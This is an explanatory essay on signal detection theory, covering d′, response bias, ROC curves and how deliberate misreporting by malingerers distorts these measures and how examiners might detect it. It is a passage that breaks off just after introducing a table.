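# How deliberate misreporting breaks the assumptions of signal detection theory

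## What signal detection theory measures and what it assumes

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people, animals and machines choose between two answers using imperfect evidence, and a method for measuring how well they do it. Radar researchers did much of the early work, and psychologists adopted the theory in the 1950s. It is now used wherever someone must decide whether something is present, such as a faint tone, a tumour on an X-ray or a weapon in a suitcase, or whether a word was on a list they learned an hour ago. Its best-known measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which estimates how well a responder can tell the two cases apart, separately from their general preference for "yes" or "no".

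The estimate depends on the responder wanting to answer correctly. Suppose a man who sees perfectly well claims to be blind, perhaps because a pension depends on it. An examiner seats him in front of a lamp and runs 200 trials. The lamp lights on half of them, in random order, and after each trial the man must say whether it was on, guessing if he has to. If he answers honestly, d′ is very high. If he ignores the lamp and answers at random, d′ is near zero, as it would be for a blind man who guessed. If he gives the wrong answer every time, d′ is large and negative, which is hard to explain by any ordinary eye defect. His eyesight is the same in all three cases, but the estimate of it changes with how he chooses to answer.

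### From answers to d′

In a yes/no task, each trial contains either a signal (S) or only noise (N). Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a foggy night when someone may or may not be walking towards you. Your brain combines a sound, a vague outline and a trace of perfume into one quantity, x, the strength of the evidence. Because the fog, the light and the nervous system all fluctuate, x varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same. It therefore has one distribution over the signal trials and another over the noise trials. In the standard model, both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation. The signal distribution has a higher mean, but the two overlap, and this overlap causes honest errors.

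The responder sets a criterion, a point on the x axis, and says "yes" whenever x lies above it. A "yes" on a signal trial is a hit and a "yes" on a no-signal trial is a false alarm. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are the shares of "yes" answers on the two kinds of trial, and they contain everything that the examiner can extract from a table of totals. Two formulas then give the theory's two measures:

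d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. The measure d′ is the distance between the means of the two evidence distributions, in standard deviations, and c is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between them. A negative c means a leaning towards "yes", and a positive c means a leaning towards "no". Texts differ in how they calculate c. Landy measures it from the mean of the noise distribution, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors drop the minus sign. Researchers now apply the same formulas to language models, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), where a hit is a model acting when it should and a false alarm is one acting when it should not.

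Suppose an honest woman takes the lamp test with the lamp turned very low. She says "yes" on 84 of the 100 lit trials and 16 of the 100 unlit ones, so H = .84 and F = .16. The z values are 0.99 and −0.99, which makes d′ about 2 and c equal to 0. A second honest woman takes the same test and has H = .98 and F = .50. Only 74 percent of her answers are right, compared with 84 percent for the first woman. But her z values are 2.05 and 0, so her d′ is also about 2, and her c is about −1. According to the theory, the two women see the lamp equally well, but the second says "yes" on weaker evidence.

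Stanislaw and Todorov regard this separation of sensitivity from bias as the theory's major contribution to psychology. They illustrate its value with older experiments in which people needed a stronger stimulus to report a swear word than a neutral word. One somewhat Freudian explanation was that perception itself shields people from unpleasant words. Another was that a false alarm is more embarrassing when the word is obscene, so people hold back until they are certain. We cannot tell from the hit rate alone which explanation is right.

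The criterion can also be described as a likelihood ratio. For any value of x, the likelihood ratio is how probable that evidence is if the signal is present, divided by how probable it is if the signal is absent. On a graph, it is the height of the signal curve at x divided by the height of the noise curve. With d′ = 2, the ratio is 1 at the midpoint, about 7.4 one standard deviation to the right, and about 0.14 one standard deviation to the left. Lee, Denison and Ma (2023) show in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* that, in the standard model with equally frequent states, the logarithm of the ratio is a straight-line function of x. Comparing x with a fixed point is therefore the same rule as comparing the likelihood ratio with a fixed number. The first woman says "yes" when the evidence favours a lit lamp at all. The second still says "yes" when the evidence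 favours an unlit lamp by seven to one.

That can be sensible. Landy derives the criterion that earns the most on average, which depends on how common signals are and what each kind of answer is worth. If lit and unlit trials are equally common and a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm, the second woman's criterion is in the right place. An airport baggage screener is in roughly this position, since a false alarm annoys a passenger and a miss may let a bomb onto the plane.

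If the criterion moves while the two distributions stay fixed, H and F rise and fall together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F over all criteria. For d′ = 2, it passes through F = .02 and H = .50 at a strict criterion, then through the first woman's point, then the second woman's. The slope at each point equals the likelihood ratio at that criterion, so an honest observer's curve starts steep and flattens steadily to the right. An experimenter can trace the curve by varying the payoffs or instructions from block to block, or by asking for confidence ratings. A five-step scale from "sure it was off" to "sure it was on" yields four points, as Landy explains, because the analyst can draw the line between "no" and "yes" in four places.

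### What the calculation takes for granted

Stanislaw and Todorov state that bias does not affect d′ when both evidence distributions are normal and have equal standard deviations. Signal detection theory also makes assumptions about the responder, and these are the ones a liar may violate. Below, g(x) is the probability that the responder says "yes" on evidence x, and V(S, yes) is the value to the responder of a "yes" on a signal trial, with V(S, no), V(N, yes) and V(N, no) defined likewise.

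1. Monotone decision rule: if x₁ is greater than x₂, then g(x₁) is at least as great as g(x₂). Stronger evidence for a signal never makes "yes" less likely.
2. Stationarity: the two evidence distributions and the rule g are the same on every trial.
3. Trial independence: given the stimulus on a trial, the answer does not depend on the stimuli or the answers of other trials.
4. Correct answers pay: V(S, yes) > V(S, no) and V(N, no) > V(N, yes).

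The formula for d′ strictly requires a hard criterion, meaning that g jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. If we allow the responder to be a little erratic, only the weaker requirement that g be monotone remains.

Even honest responders do not fully meet some of these conditions. de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, call a static criterion a "crucial assumption" of the theory, necessary for computing d′ and c from pooled answers, and then give reasons to doubt it. Criteria vary from trial to trial, and successive answers usually correlate even when the stimuli are perfectly randomized. Criterion variability that the analysis ignores biases the estimates. The rats and pigeons in their study shifted their criteria in response to the rewards they had collected, and settled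 on criteria that maximized reward. A static criterion is therefore an approximation at best, though the drift in such cases is modest and the animals were still trying to answer correctly, since only correct responses were rewarded.

This fourth condition usually goes without saying. Landy comes close to stating it, with the remark that correct answers "typically" have positive values and errors negative ones. What hangs on that "typically" is visible in his derivation. A responder who wants the highest expected value says "yes" whenever

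P(S|x) · [V(S, yes) − V(S, no)] ≥ P(N|x) · [V(N, no) − V(N, yes)]

where P(S|x) is the probability of a signal given the evidence. If both brackets are positive, dividing through gives the familiar rule: say "yes" when the likelihood ratio is high enough. Now let errors be worth more than correct answers, so that both brackets are negative. Dividing by a negative number flips the inequality, and the same value-seeking responder says "yes" when the likelihood ratio is low enough. Nobody has become irrational or lost any eyesight. The fourth condition is what makes the first one reasonable to expect, and when the payoffs turn round, the decision rule turns with them.

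The man with the pension cares only about the conclusion the examiner draws from the whole answer sheet, so no single answer, right or wrong, has any value to him by itself. A strategic responder is someone who, like him, chooses answers for their effect on the examiner's conclusion. No table with four values V can describe such a responder's incentives.

An examiner cannot check any of the conditions from a single pair of H and F. Landy explains this in terms of degrees of freedom, since the data supply two numbers and the model has two free parameters, d′ and c. Any H and F strictly between 0 and 1 correspond to exactly one d′ and one c, so the model fits every such result perfectly, including results that a liar made up. Stanislaw and Todorov say that a yes/no task cannot test the normal and equal-variance conditions. It cannot test the four conditions above either. The model fits even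 a hit rate below the false-alarm rate, with a negative d′. To find that result suspicious, an examiner has to assume, from outside the model, that real evidence distributions don't come in the wrong order.

In *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) say that people often misunderstand which parts of the theory are testable. They worked out testable consequences of five properties of signal detection models, including a monotonicity condition on the likelihood ratio, and ran experiments designed to test them. The theory did well, which supports it as a model of memory judgments, but that support doesn't extend to people who have a reason to fail. Collecting confidence ratings doesn't solve the problem, because such a person can falsify them as easily as yes/no answers, and an ROC curve built from false ratings describes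 only those ratings.

### Bias moves the criterion, misreporting changes the rule

The theory's parameter for response bias doesn't account for lying, because a response bias only moves the criterion. The responder demands more or less evidence before saying "yes", so the point (F, H) moves along the same ROC curve and d′ stays the same. The theory allows for this shift to be deliberate. In *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, participants showed voluntary control of their bias on every measure examined except one.

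So a person who tries to look blind merely by being reluctant to say "yes" will do it badly. If the first woman, whose true d′ is 2, moves her criterion one standard deviation to the right, her hit rate drops from .84 to .50, which looks like poor sight. But her false-alarm rate also drops, to .02, so d′ is still 2. The measure fails only if she says "no" on all 200 trials, because both rates are then zero and z has no finite value. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers set d′ to 0 in this case, but such a record contains no information about whether she can see.

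Misreporting changes g itself. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) notes that the theory needs a further step after the comparison with the criterion, to translate the internal decision into an overt answer. Misreporting can occur at this step. For an honest responder the step is trivial, and most treatments skip it, but a strategic responder can reach the honest decision and then give a different answer. We therefore distinguish true d′, the actual separation of the responder's evidence distributions, from observed d′, the value the formula yields from the answers given. For an honest responder who meets the conditions, the two agree apart from sampling error.

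Feigning (performing badly on purpose to fake an impairment) can push a sensitivity score far down. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* reports a yes/no memory test given to 20 people told to malinger and 20 who were not. The discrimination index averaged .17 in the first group and .76 in the second. The malingerers also wrongly answered "no" 9.65 times on average, against 2.85 times for the others. Their index scores were twice as spread out, with a standard deviation of .30 against .15. Some of that spread may come from differences in ability, but people told to fail can also do so in several ways, at least four of which have different consequences for the theory. The first woman, with true d′ = 2 and c = 0, serves as the example for each.

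The simplest rule is full reversal, which means always giving the opposite of the honest answer. Her rates become H = .16 and F = .84, and observed d′ is −2. The rule is stationary and the trials are independent, so only the first and fourth conditions fail. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability and was repeatedly asked which of two sets of coins was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time, in more than ten trials. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values of d′ to sampling error or to "response confusion", in which someone says "yes" while intending "no", but this explanation leaves out people who give the wrong answer on purpose.

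She could instead lie on a random share of trials, q, called the lie rate. With q = .35 her hit rate falls to about .60 and her false-alarm rate rises to about .40, which gives an observed d′ of roughly 0.5. An honest person with much weaker sight would produce the same two rates. The strategy is hard to detect because it satisfies the first three conditions as long as q stays below one half. Stronger evidence still makes "yes" more likely, and the lying only softens the hard criterion. At q = .50 her answers carry no information about the lamp, as if she had tossed a coin. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that a substantial proportion of malingerers randomize their answers on purpose, and that a test which looks for scores below chance misses them.

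A more selective liar answers honestly when the evidence is close to her criterion and lies only when she is sure, which is when the evidence is far from the criterion on either side. If "far" means more than one standard deviation, her answers run "yes", "no", "yes", "no" as the evidence goes from weak to strong, and no single criterion can reproduce that pattern. Her rates are about H = .36 and F = .64, which gives an observed d′ of −0.7. This pattern breaks the monotone rule and is one source of an improper ROC curve, one whose slope does not fall steadily from left to right.

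The last way is to aim for a score chosen in advance, by keeping a running count and getting enough trials wrong to reach it. Each answer then depends on the answers before it, so trial independence fails. Stationarity fails too, because the responder's rule on trial 180 depends on how the first 179 went. The man with the pension, who sees every flash, could answer exactly 100 of his 200 trials correctly. If there are equal numbers of lit and unlit trials, H and F are then equal whichever trials he gets wrong, and his observed d′ is exactly zero. A blind man who honestly guessed would usually have an observed d′ slightly above or below zero.

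## Theory: reversed and mixed decision rules and the ROC curves they produce

The payoffs determine whether the honest answer is also the best one for the responder. The inequality from Landy given earlier applies to every set of payoffs, including those that reward errors. A is V(S, yes) − V(S, no), the gain from being right instead of wrong when the lamp is lit, and B is V(N, no) − V(N, yes), the same gain when the lamp is off.

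The signs of A and B decide what kind of rule comes out.

- A and B both positive: say "yes" when the likelihood ratio is at least k, where k = [P(N) / P(S)] · (B / A).
- A and B both negative: say "yes" when the likelihood ratio is at most k.
- A positive and B negative: say "yes" every time.
- A negative and B positive: say "no" every time.

A burglary suspect is in the last position if the police show him objects, some from the burgled house and some not, and ask whether he recognises each one. "No" helps him whether or not the object came from the house, so his answer doesn't depend on what he remembers. If A and B are both zero, all answers are equally good. The man with the pension is in this situation if we consider one trial at a time.

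A responder who profits from errors can still have a bias. Suppose lit and unlit trials are equally common, and a wrong answer on an unlit trial is worth 7.4 times as much to her as a wrong answer on a lit one. Then k is 7.4, and she says "yes" unless the evidence that the lamp was lit is strong. If her true d′ is 2, this gives H = .50 and F = .98. Varying the relative value of the two errors would trace out a whole ROC curve for her, as it would for an honest observer, and her curve would be the honest one rotated 180 degrees.

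Under each of these rules, the probability of a "yes" rises with the evidence, falls with it or stays the same. So as long as the likelihood ratio rises with x, no table of four payoffs gives a responder a positive reason to say "yes" to weak evidence, "no" to stronger evidence and "yes" again to still stronger evidence. A responder who deliberately does this has some aim that the table leaves out. She may, for instance, care how her whole record looks or dislike lying.

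### Why a liar might lie only when she is sure

The first woman from the lamp test has a true d′ of 2. To simplify the arithmetic, we put zero midway between her two evidence distributions, so that x is normally distributed with a mean of +1 on lit trials and −1 on unlit trials, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. The likelihood ratio is then e²ˣ, and her honest rule is to say "yes" when x is above 0.

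She now wants the examiner to believe that she sees very little. If she gives the opposite of every honest answer, her observed d′ is −2, which is likely to make the examiner suspicious. A believable score is near zero, and she can't reach it with a single cut-off. Wherever she puts the cut-off, her observed d′ is +2 if she says "yes" above it and −2 if she says "yes" below it. The points produced by these two rules form the upper and lower edges of a lens-shaped region on the ROC plot. She can reach any pair of rates inside the lens, but only if she lies at random or uses more than one cut-off. *Decomposing and Tracing Mutual Information by Quantifying Reachable Decision Regions* makes the same distinction for classifiers, between the curve produced by moving one threshold and the larger set of rates achievable from the classifier's output.

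The simplest way for her to get into the lens is to answer each trial by coin toss. This gives H = F = .50 and an observed d′ of zero. It also means giving the opposite of her honest answer on half the trials, which is fine if lying has no drawbacks for her. But lying may take effort, make her uncomfortable, or cause a pause that the examiner could notice. In that case she wants each lie to lower her score as much as possible, and some lies lower it much more than others.

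If x = 2, the odds that the lamp was lit are about 55 to 1, so her honest answer has a 98 percent chance of being right. A lie cuts that chance to 2 percent. If x = 0.1, her honest answer has only a 55 percent chance of being right, and a lie cuts it to 45 percent, which hardly changes her expected score. In general, a lie lowers her chance of a correct answer by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the honest answer is right. In this example, 2p − 1 equals tanh |x|, which increases with |x|. To reach a given score with the fewest lies, she should therefore lie on the trials where |x| is largest and answer honestly on the rest.

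If she lies whenever |x| exceeds 1, her observed d′ is −0.70, which is lower than she needs. Raising the limit to about 1.39 makes H and F both .50, so her observed d′ is zero. She then lies on about 36 percent of trials, or roughly 72 out of 200, compared with 100 if she had used a coin flip to decide when to lie.

We get the same kind of rule if we penalize lying directly. Suppose each wrong answer is worth 1 to her and each lie carries a penalty of m. She then lies when tanh |x| is greater than m. If m is zero, she reverses every answer. If m is .76, she lies only when |x| exceeds 1, and if m is .88, only when |x| exceeds about 1.39. If m is 1 or more, she always answers honestly. The four-payoff table could not include this penalty, because its payoffs depend only on the lamp and the answer given, while the penalty depends on whether that answer differs from the one she believes.

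She could also do the opposite and lie only when she is unsure. Someone might choose this believing that a person with bad eyes would still see the clearest flashes but make mistakes on the faint ones. Lying whenever |x| is below 1 gives H = .64 and F = .36, so the observed d′ is +0.70, and the totals look like those of an honest person with weak sight. To reduce d′ to zero, however, she would have to lie whenever |x| is below 1.39, which is on about 128 of the 200 trials.

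Both policies assume that she can judge reasonably well how strong her evidence is. If her certainty is only weakly related to x, she will tell some of her lies on trials where they have little effect, and she will need more lies to reach the same score.

### The ROC curve of someone who swaps her "sure" answers

The examiner can't tell from a single pair of rates that the woman who lies when sure used several cut-offs, but confidence ratings give him more data. Suppose he offers four ratings, "sure it was on", "probably on", "probably off" and "sure it was off", and that her honest rating would be one of the "sure" ones when |x| exceeds 1. She gives the two "probably" ratings honestly but swaps the two "sure" ones. The table shows the results for 100 lit and 100 unlit trials.

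| Evidence x | Lit trials | Unlit trials | Likelihood ratio | Honest rating | Rating she gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 50 | 2 | 22 | Sure on | Sure off |
| 0 to 1 | 34 | 14 | 2.5 | Probably on | Probably on |
| −1 to 0 | 14 | 34 | 0.4 | Probably off | Probably off |
| Below −1 | 2 | 50 | 0.05 | Sure off | Sure on |

Adding up her ratings from "sure on" downwards gives three (F, H) points for her ROC curve: (.50, .02), (.64, .36) and (.98, .50). If she had answered honestly, the points would have been (.02, .50), (.16, .84) and (.50, .98).

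The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen lit trial has a higher rating than a randomly chosen unlit one, with ties counting as half. Her honest ratings give an area of .90, and her false ones give about .20. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, propose verbal labels for such values. On their scale her eyesight goes from "strong" to "abysmal", although she has only exchanged two ratings.

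Her curve also has an improper shape. With ratings, the curve consists of straight segments, and the slope of each segment is the likelihood ratio of one category. An honest woman's slopes would fall from left to right, from 22 to 2.5, 0.4 and 0.05, but this woman's slopes are 0.05, 2.5, 0.4 and 22, so they rise, fall and rise again.

Gneiting and Vogel found no earlier rigorous treatment of this connection, so they prove that it holds in both directions. An ROC curve is concave (its slope never increases from left to right) exactly when the likelihood ratio never falls as the rating rises, or equivalently, when a higher rating never makes the signal less probable. They give separate proofs for continuous evidence and for a limited set of categories like the four above. They also show that any curve that joins the bottom left corner of the plot to the top right without going down is the ROC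 curve of some pair of distributions. An examiner therefore can't dismiss a strange curve as mathematically impossible, and can only conclude that the ratings behind it don't put the trials in order of likelihood ratio, then look for the reason.

### Relabelling keeps the information and randomising destroys it

The examiner knows which trials were lit, so he can correct the woman's curve. He calculates the likelihood ratio for each of her four ratings and sorts the ratings from the highest ratio to the lowest, instead of by their names. "Sure off" comes first with a ratio of 22, and "sure on" comes last with 0.05. Plotted in this order, her ratings give the points (.02, .50), (.16, .84) and (.50, .98). These are the same points as on the honest curve, so the area under the curve returns to .90.

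This works because she renamed the categories without mixing them. Each rating still corresponds to one range of evidence, so whoever finds the right order can undo the renaming. Gneiting and Vogel prove more generally that the ROC curve, together with how often each rating and the signal occur, determines the joint distribution of ratings and signals. The misleading curve therefore contains the same information as the honest one, in the wrong order.

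Suppose instead that she lies at random, reversing her honest rating with probability .35 on each trial, so that "sure on" becomes "sure off" and "probably on" becomes "probably off". Every category now contains both honest and reversed ratings. Of 100 lit trials about 33 get the rating "sure on", and of 100 unlit trials about 19 do. The likelihood ratio for that rating drops from 22 to about 1.8. The area under the curve is .62, and the slopes fall steadily from left to right, so the curve is proper and re-sorting the categories cannot improve it. The examiner cannot tell from the ratings which "sure on" responses were honest.

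A similar loss occurs when a selective liar gives plain yes/no answers. Her "yes" covers two separate ranges of evidence, x between 0 and 1 and x below −1, and the examiner can't tell them apart. Swapping the labels changes her observed d′ from −0.70 to +0.70, still far short of 2. So a fixed rule preserves all the information only if it gives different answers whenever the honest answers would have differed. Full reversal does this with two answers, and swapping the "sure" ratings does it with four.

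Re-sorting can make a guesser appear to see a little, because any set of ratings sorted by its own observed likelihood ratios produces a proper curve with an area of at least .50. When a blind man guesses, lit trials will by chance be slightly more common in some rating category, and sorting will put that category first. The examiner can guard against this by finding the order from one half of the trials and computing the area from the other half. The woman's order will carry over to the second half if she keeps to her rule, but the guesser's will not.

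The standard repair in radiology and statistics, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, fails badly here. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (Tcheuko and Samuelson, 2013) describes how it merges two neighbouring categories whose slopes are in the wrong order, and repeats this until the slopes fall steadily from left to right. The result is the tightest concave curve that lies on or above the original. For the woman who swaps her "sure" ratings, the algorithm first merges "sure on" with "probably on", which gives a combined ratio of 0.57, and then "probably off" with "sure off", which gives 1.75. These two merged categories are also in the wrong order, so it merges them too. That leaves a single category, so the curve is the diagonal and the area is .50, which wrongly implies that a woman with good eyesight sees nothing.

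The algorithm does what it should when the observer is honest. Tcheuko and Samuelson explicitly assume that a human observer has no reason to give the lowest ratings to images that contain a signal, and that the worst anyone could do with a barely perceptible signal is to guess. This is reasonable for radiologists at work but false for someone with a pension at stake. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) guarantees, for the same kind of correction, that the corrected curve is never further from the true curve than the uncorrected one. But the guarantee applies where the true curve is the optimal one, and the curve of a responder who scrambles her ratings is not.

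Other methods build in the assumption. *Chapter 7 Proper ROC models* lists at least four ways to fit curves that are always proper. The best known comes from Charles Metz and Xiaochuan Pan, whose main paper on it appeared in 1999. Their model starts from two normal distributions and assumes that the observer's rating rises with the likelihood ratio, not with the raw evidence. This removes strange shapes caused by the normal distributions themselves, but the fitted curve can never show that somebody put the ratings in the wrong order. An examiner who suspects deliberate errors should therefore look at the unsmoothed points first.

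### Improper is not the same as below the diagonal

An ROC curve is improper when the ratings are not in order of likelihood ratio, and it falls below the diagonal when the observer gives higher ratings to noise than to signals. These are separate properties, but they are easy to confuse because the woman who swaps her "sure" ratings produces both at once.

Full reversal shows the difference most clearly. If the woman swaps all four ratings with their mirror images, her points are (.50, .02), (.84, .16) and (.98, .50), and the area is .10. The slopes rise steadily, from 0.05 to 0.4, 2.5 and 22, so the curve bows downward and is not proper as drawn. But her ratings are in exactly the reverse of the correct order, so if the examiner reads "on" as "off" throughout, the curve becomes proper and the area becomes .90. What this result implies about her knowledge is a separate question.

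Reading "on" as "off" in the same way for the woman who swapped only her "sure" ratings moves her points to (.02, .50), (.36, .64) and (.50, .98). The whole curve now lies above the diagonal and the area is .80, but the slopes are 22, 0.4, 2.5 and 0.05, so the curve still has a dent in the middle. A woman who is honest when she is sure and lies when she is not would produce exactly the same curve. An examiner who checks only whether the area is above .50 would see nothing wrong with her results, since .80 is a respectable area.

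The full reverser and the woman who swaps only her "sure" ratings have the same two outer ROC points and differ only in the middle one, which is (.84, .16) for the first and (.64, .36) for the second. An examiner with only two points per person could confuse them.

Authors define proper ROC curves differently. Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, follow James Egan's 1975 book in calling a curve proper if the evidence behind it rises with the likelihood ratio. Such a curve is concave and never crosses the diagonal. *Chapter 7 Proper ROC models* describes proper curves only as those that do not cross the diagonal, a definition that could include a curve with a dent above the diagonal. The figures in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* show one improper curve that crosses the diagonal and another that doesn't.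 Gneiting and Vogel point out that machine-learning researchers usually use "convex" for the curves mathematicians call concave, as do Tcheuko and Samuelson.

### Honest ways to get the same curves

An improper ROC curve, or one below the diagonal, doesn't by itself show that anyone lied, because honest people also produce such curves for several reasons. Each reason tends to leave traces that an examiner can look for.

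The most harmless cause of such curves is a misunderstanding about the answers. A man who thinks the left button means "off" when it means "on" will produce a full reversal, and no analysis of his answers can distinguish him from someone who reverses on purpose. A misread confidence scale gives a different result. Suppose an honest woman with a true d′ of 2 answers "on" or "off" and then adds a 1 or a 2 for confidence, but she takes 1 to mean "sure" when the examiner takes it to mean "unsure". The points on her ROC curve are (.14, .34), (.16, .84) and (.66, .86). The curve is improper, and its area is only .78. But the middle point is correct because it depends only on "on" and "off", so d′ from her yes/no answers is still 2. The examiner can deal with both mistakes by running practice trials with an unmistakable stimulus and asking the person being tested to explain the scale in their own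 words.

Some test items mislead most people, and these can produce a more awkward imitation of lying. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and those who believe it may be quite sure. Suppose a quiz has 100 true and 100 false statements, and an honest woman rates each one on the four-step scale. On 20 statements of each kind she has a firm but mistaken belief, and she does moderately well on the others. Her results might look like this:

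| Rating | True statements | False statements | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure true | 10 | 25 | 0.4 |
| Probably true | 45 | 20 | 2.25 |
| Probably false | 20 | 45 | 0.44 |
| Sure false | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |

Her points are (.25, .10), (.45, .55) and (.90, .75). The curve starts below the diagonal, rises above it and then falls below it again. Its slopes alternate between shallow and steep in the same order as those of the woman who swapped her "sure" ratings. In both cases the most confident answers are the least accurate, so the curve can't show which woman is lying and which has been fooled.

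Misleading items can also have the same effect as random lying. If 35 percent of the statements mislead her as strongly as the rest inform her, and her d′ on the rest is 2, she has H = .60 and F = .40. The liar with a lie rate of .35 has the same rates, and the curve is proper in both cases. If more than half of the statements mislead her, she falls below the diagonal even though she answers honestly every time.

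The best check is to give the same items to people who have no reason to fail. If the woman errs because some statements are misleading, those statements should fool many of these people too, and her errors should fall mostly on the same items as theirs. A liar who deliberately misses the items she is surest of will tend to make errors on items the others find easy. Misleading items are a much less plausible explanation when the task is to say whether a lamp is on or off, since it is hard to see how a lit lamp could convince most people that it was unlit.

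Unequal variances are a third cause, and they can make even the honest rule non-monotone. Landy describes a case in which the signal distribution has three times the standard deviation of the noise distribution. Very low values of x, like very high ones, are then more likely on signal trials, because the wider distribution extends further in both directions. Under the best honest rule, the observer says "yes" when x is above an upper cut-off or below a lower one. Suppose the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the signal has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. If signals are present on half the trials and the payoffs are symmetric, the observer does best to say "yes" above 1.49 and below −1.99. About 78 percent of the answers are then right, compared with 75 percent for the upper cut-off alone. The assumption that a larger x never makes an honest "yes" less likely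 therefore holds only where a larger x is stronger evidence of a signal.

An observer who ignores this and uses a single cut-off will have an improper curve. In the example, the curve crosses the diagonal where both rates are .84 and stays slightly below it from there to the corner, a shape researchers call a hook. Gneiting and Vogel note that with two normal distributions the curve is concave only if the standard deviations are equal, so strictly speaking almost every real data set fitted this way gives an improper curve. The hook is usually far too small to see. If the signal's standard deviation is 1.25 instead of 3 and nothing else changes, the crossing point moves to eight standard deviations from the mean of the noise, where practically no trials fall.

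Hooks of this kind appear at one end of the curve. Hillis and colleagues plot extreme cases in which the hook is in the upper right corner when the signal distribution is much wider than the noise distribution, and in the lower left when it is much narrower. The curve for the woman who swaps her "sure" ratings has the wrong slope at both ends. Hillis and colleagues also cite Pan and Metz's observation that hooks do not appear in curves fitted to reliable data, which suggests that many published hooks come from the fitting and not from the observers. A large, repeatable hook in plenty of data would therefore need an explanation other than a slightly wide distribution.

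Sampling error is probably the most common reason an ROC curve fails to be concave. Gneiting and Vogel remark that empirical ROC curves are typically not concave, since a few trials in the wrong category are enough to put two neighbouring slopes out of order. Tcheuko and Samuelson give an example from a study by Chan and colleagues, in which radiologists rated X-ray images of tiny calcium deposits in the breast from one to ten for how likely the deposits were to be malignant. One radiologist's curve had two dents, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm had to merge ten categories into six to remove them. Tcheuko and Samuelson attribute the dents to chance, because they are confident that doctors do not systematically give lower ratings to images with malignant lesions. The average curve across all the radiologists supports this explanation.

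An examiner can calculate how far chance is likely to move a curve, though. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* gives a bound on the gap between an empirical curve and the true one, measured by how far we would have to shift the true curve both sideways and vertically to cover it. For 200 independent trials, half of them lit, the chance of a gap larger than about .15 is at most 5 percent. The first point of the woman who swaps her "sure" ratings, at (.50, .02), is .24 from the diagonal on this measure, too far for bad luck to plausibly explain it in an honest guesser. The dent in the curve of a woman who lies only when she is unsure is much shallower, and in 200 trials it would be harder to tell from the dents that honest radiologists produce. More trials would make it easier to distinguish, because accidental dents shrink and hers would stay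 where it is as long as she kept to the same rule.

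## Theory: what a liar's d′ can and cannot reveal about knowledge

Stanislaw and Todorov give the usual reading of d′, in which zero means that the responder can't tell signals from noise and larger values mean that the responder can tell them apart better. This reading fails for the sighted man who answers at random, but a liar's d′ can still reveal something about what the liar knows. Lying can hide any amount of knowledge, but it can't create the appearance of knowledge the liar lacks, so some liars' scores set a minimum on what they can see.

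### What random lying does to d′ and c

A responder who lies at random with lie rate q can say "yes" on a lit trial in two ways. Either her honest answer is "yes" and she gives it, or her honest answer is "no" and she reverses it. The same holds for unlit trials, so if H and F are her honest rates, the examiner sees

observed H = (1 − q)H + q(1 − H)

observed F = (1 − q)F + q(1 − F)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

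observed H − observed F = (1 − 2q)(H − F)

Random lying therefore multiplies the gap between the two rates by 1 − 2q. Lying on a quarter of the trials halves the gap, lying on half of them closes it, and lying on more than half makes it negative. As q rises from 0 to 1, the responder's point on the ROC plot moves in a straight line from its honest position, through the centre, to the opposite position.

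The table applies the formula to the two honest women from the lamp test, who both have a true d′ of 2. The first has a true c of 0 and the second a true c of −1.

| Lie rate q | First woman: H, F | Observed d′ | Observed c | Second woman: H, F | Observed d′ | Observed c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .84, .16 | 2.00 | 0 | .98, .50 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| .25 | .67, .33 | 0.88 | 0 | .74, .50 | 0.64 | −0.32 |
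| .50 | .50, .50 | 0 | 0 | .50, .50 | 0 | 0 |
| .75 | .33, .67 | −0.88 | 0 | .26, .50 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1 | .16, .84 | −2.00 | 0 | .02, .50 | −2.00 | 1.00 |

The two women see equally well and lie equally often, but at q = .25 one has an observed d′ of 0.88 and the other 0.64. A third woman with the same eyesight and a true c of −2 would have only 0.23. Random lying therefore makes d′ depend on the criterion. This happens because the z conversion stretches differences between proportions near 0 or 1. A woman with an extreme criterion has honest rates in that range, where a small gap between them gives a large d′. Lying pulls both rates towards the middle, where the same gap gives a much smaller d′.

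Lying also distorts the estimate of bias. The first woman's c stays at 0 because she has no bias to distort. The second woman is strongly inclined to say "yes", but she looks only mildly inclined to when q = .25 and slightly reluctant when q = .75. The standard formulas have no term for lying, so its effects appear in d′ and c.

People who feign blindness may prefer to lie in one direction only, by denying flashes they saw. Suppose the first woman changes half of her honest "yes" answers to "no" and leaves her honest "no" answers alone. She then lies on a quarter of all trials, as in the second row of the table, but her rates are now H = .42 and F = .08. Her observed d′ and c are 1.21 and 0.80. She looks like a cautious woman with fairly weak sight, and she has hidden less of her ability than if she had told the same number of lies at random in both directions.

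### Running the calculation backwards

The examiner has to work backward from a hit rate of .67 and a false-alarm rate of .33, which give d′ = 0.88, to how well the woman sees. If he allows for random lying and assumes that her honest criterion is unbiased, each row below fits his data perfectly.

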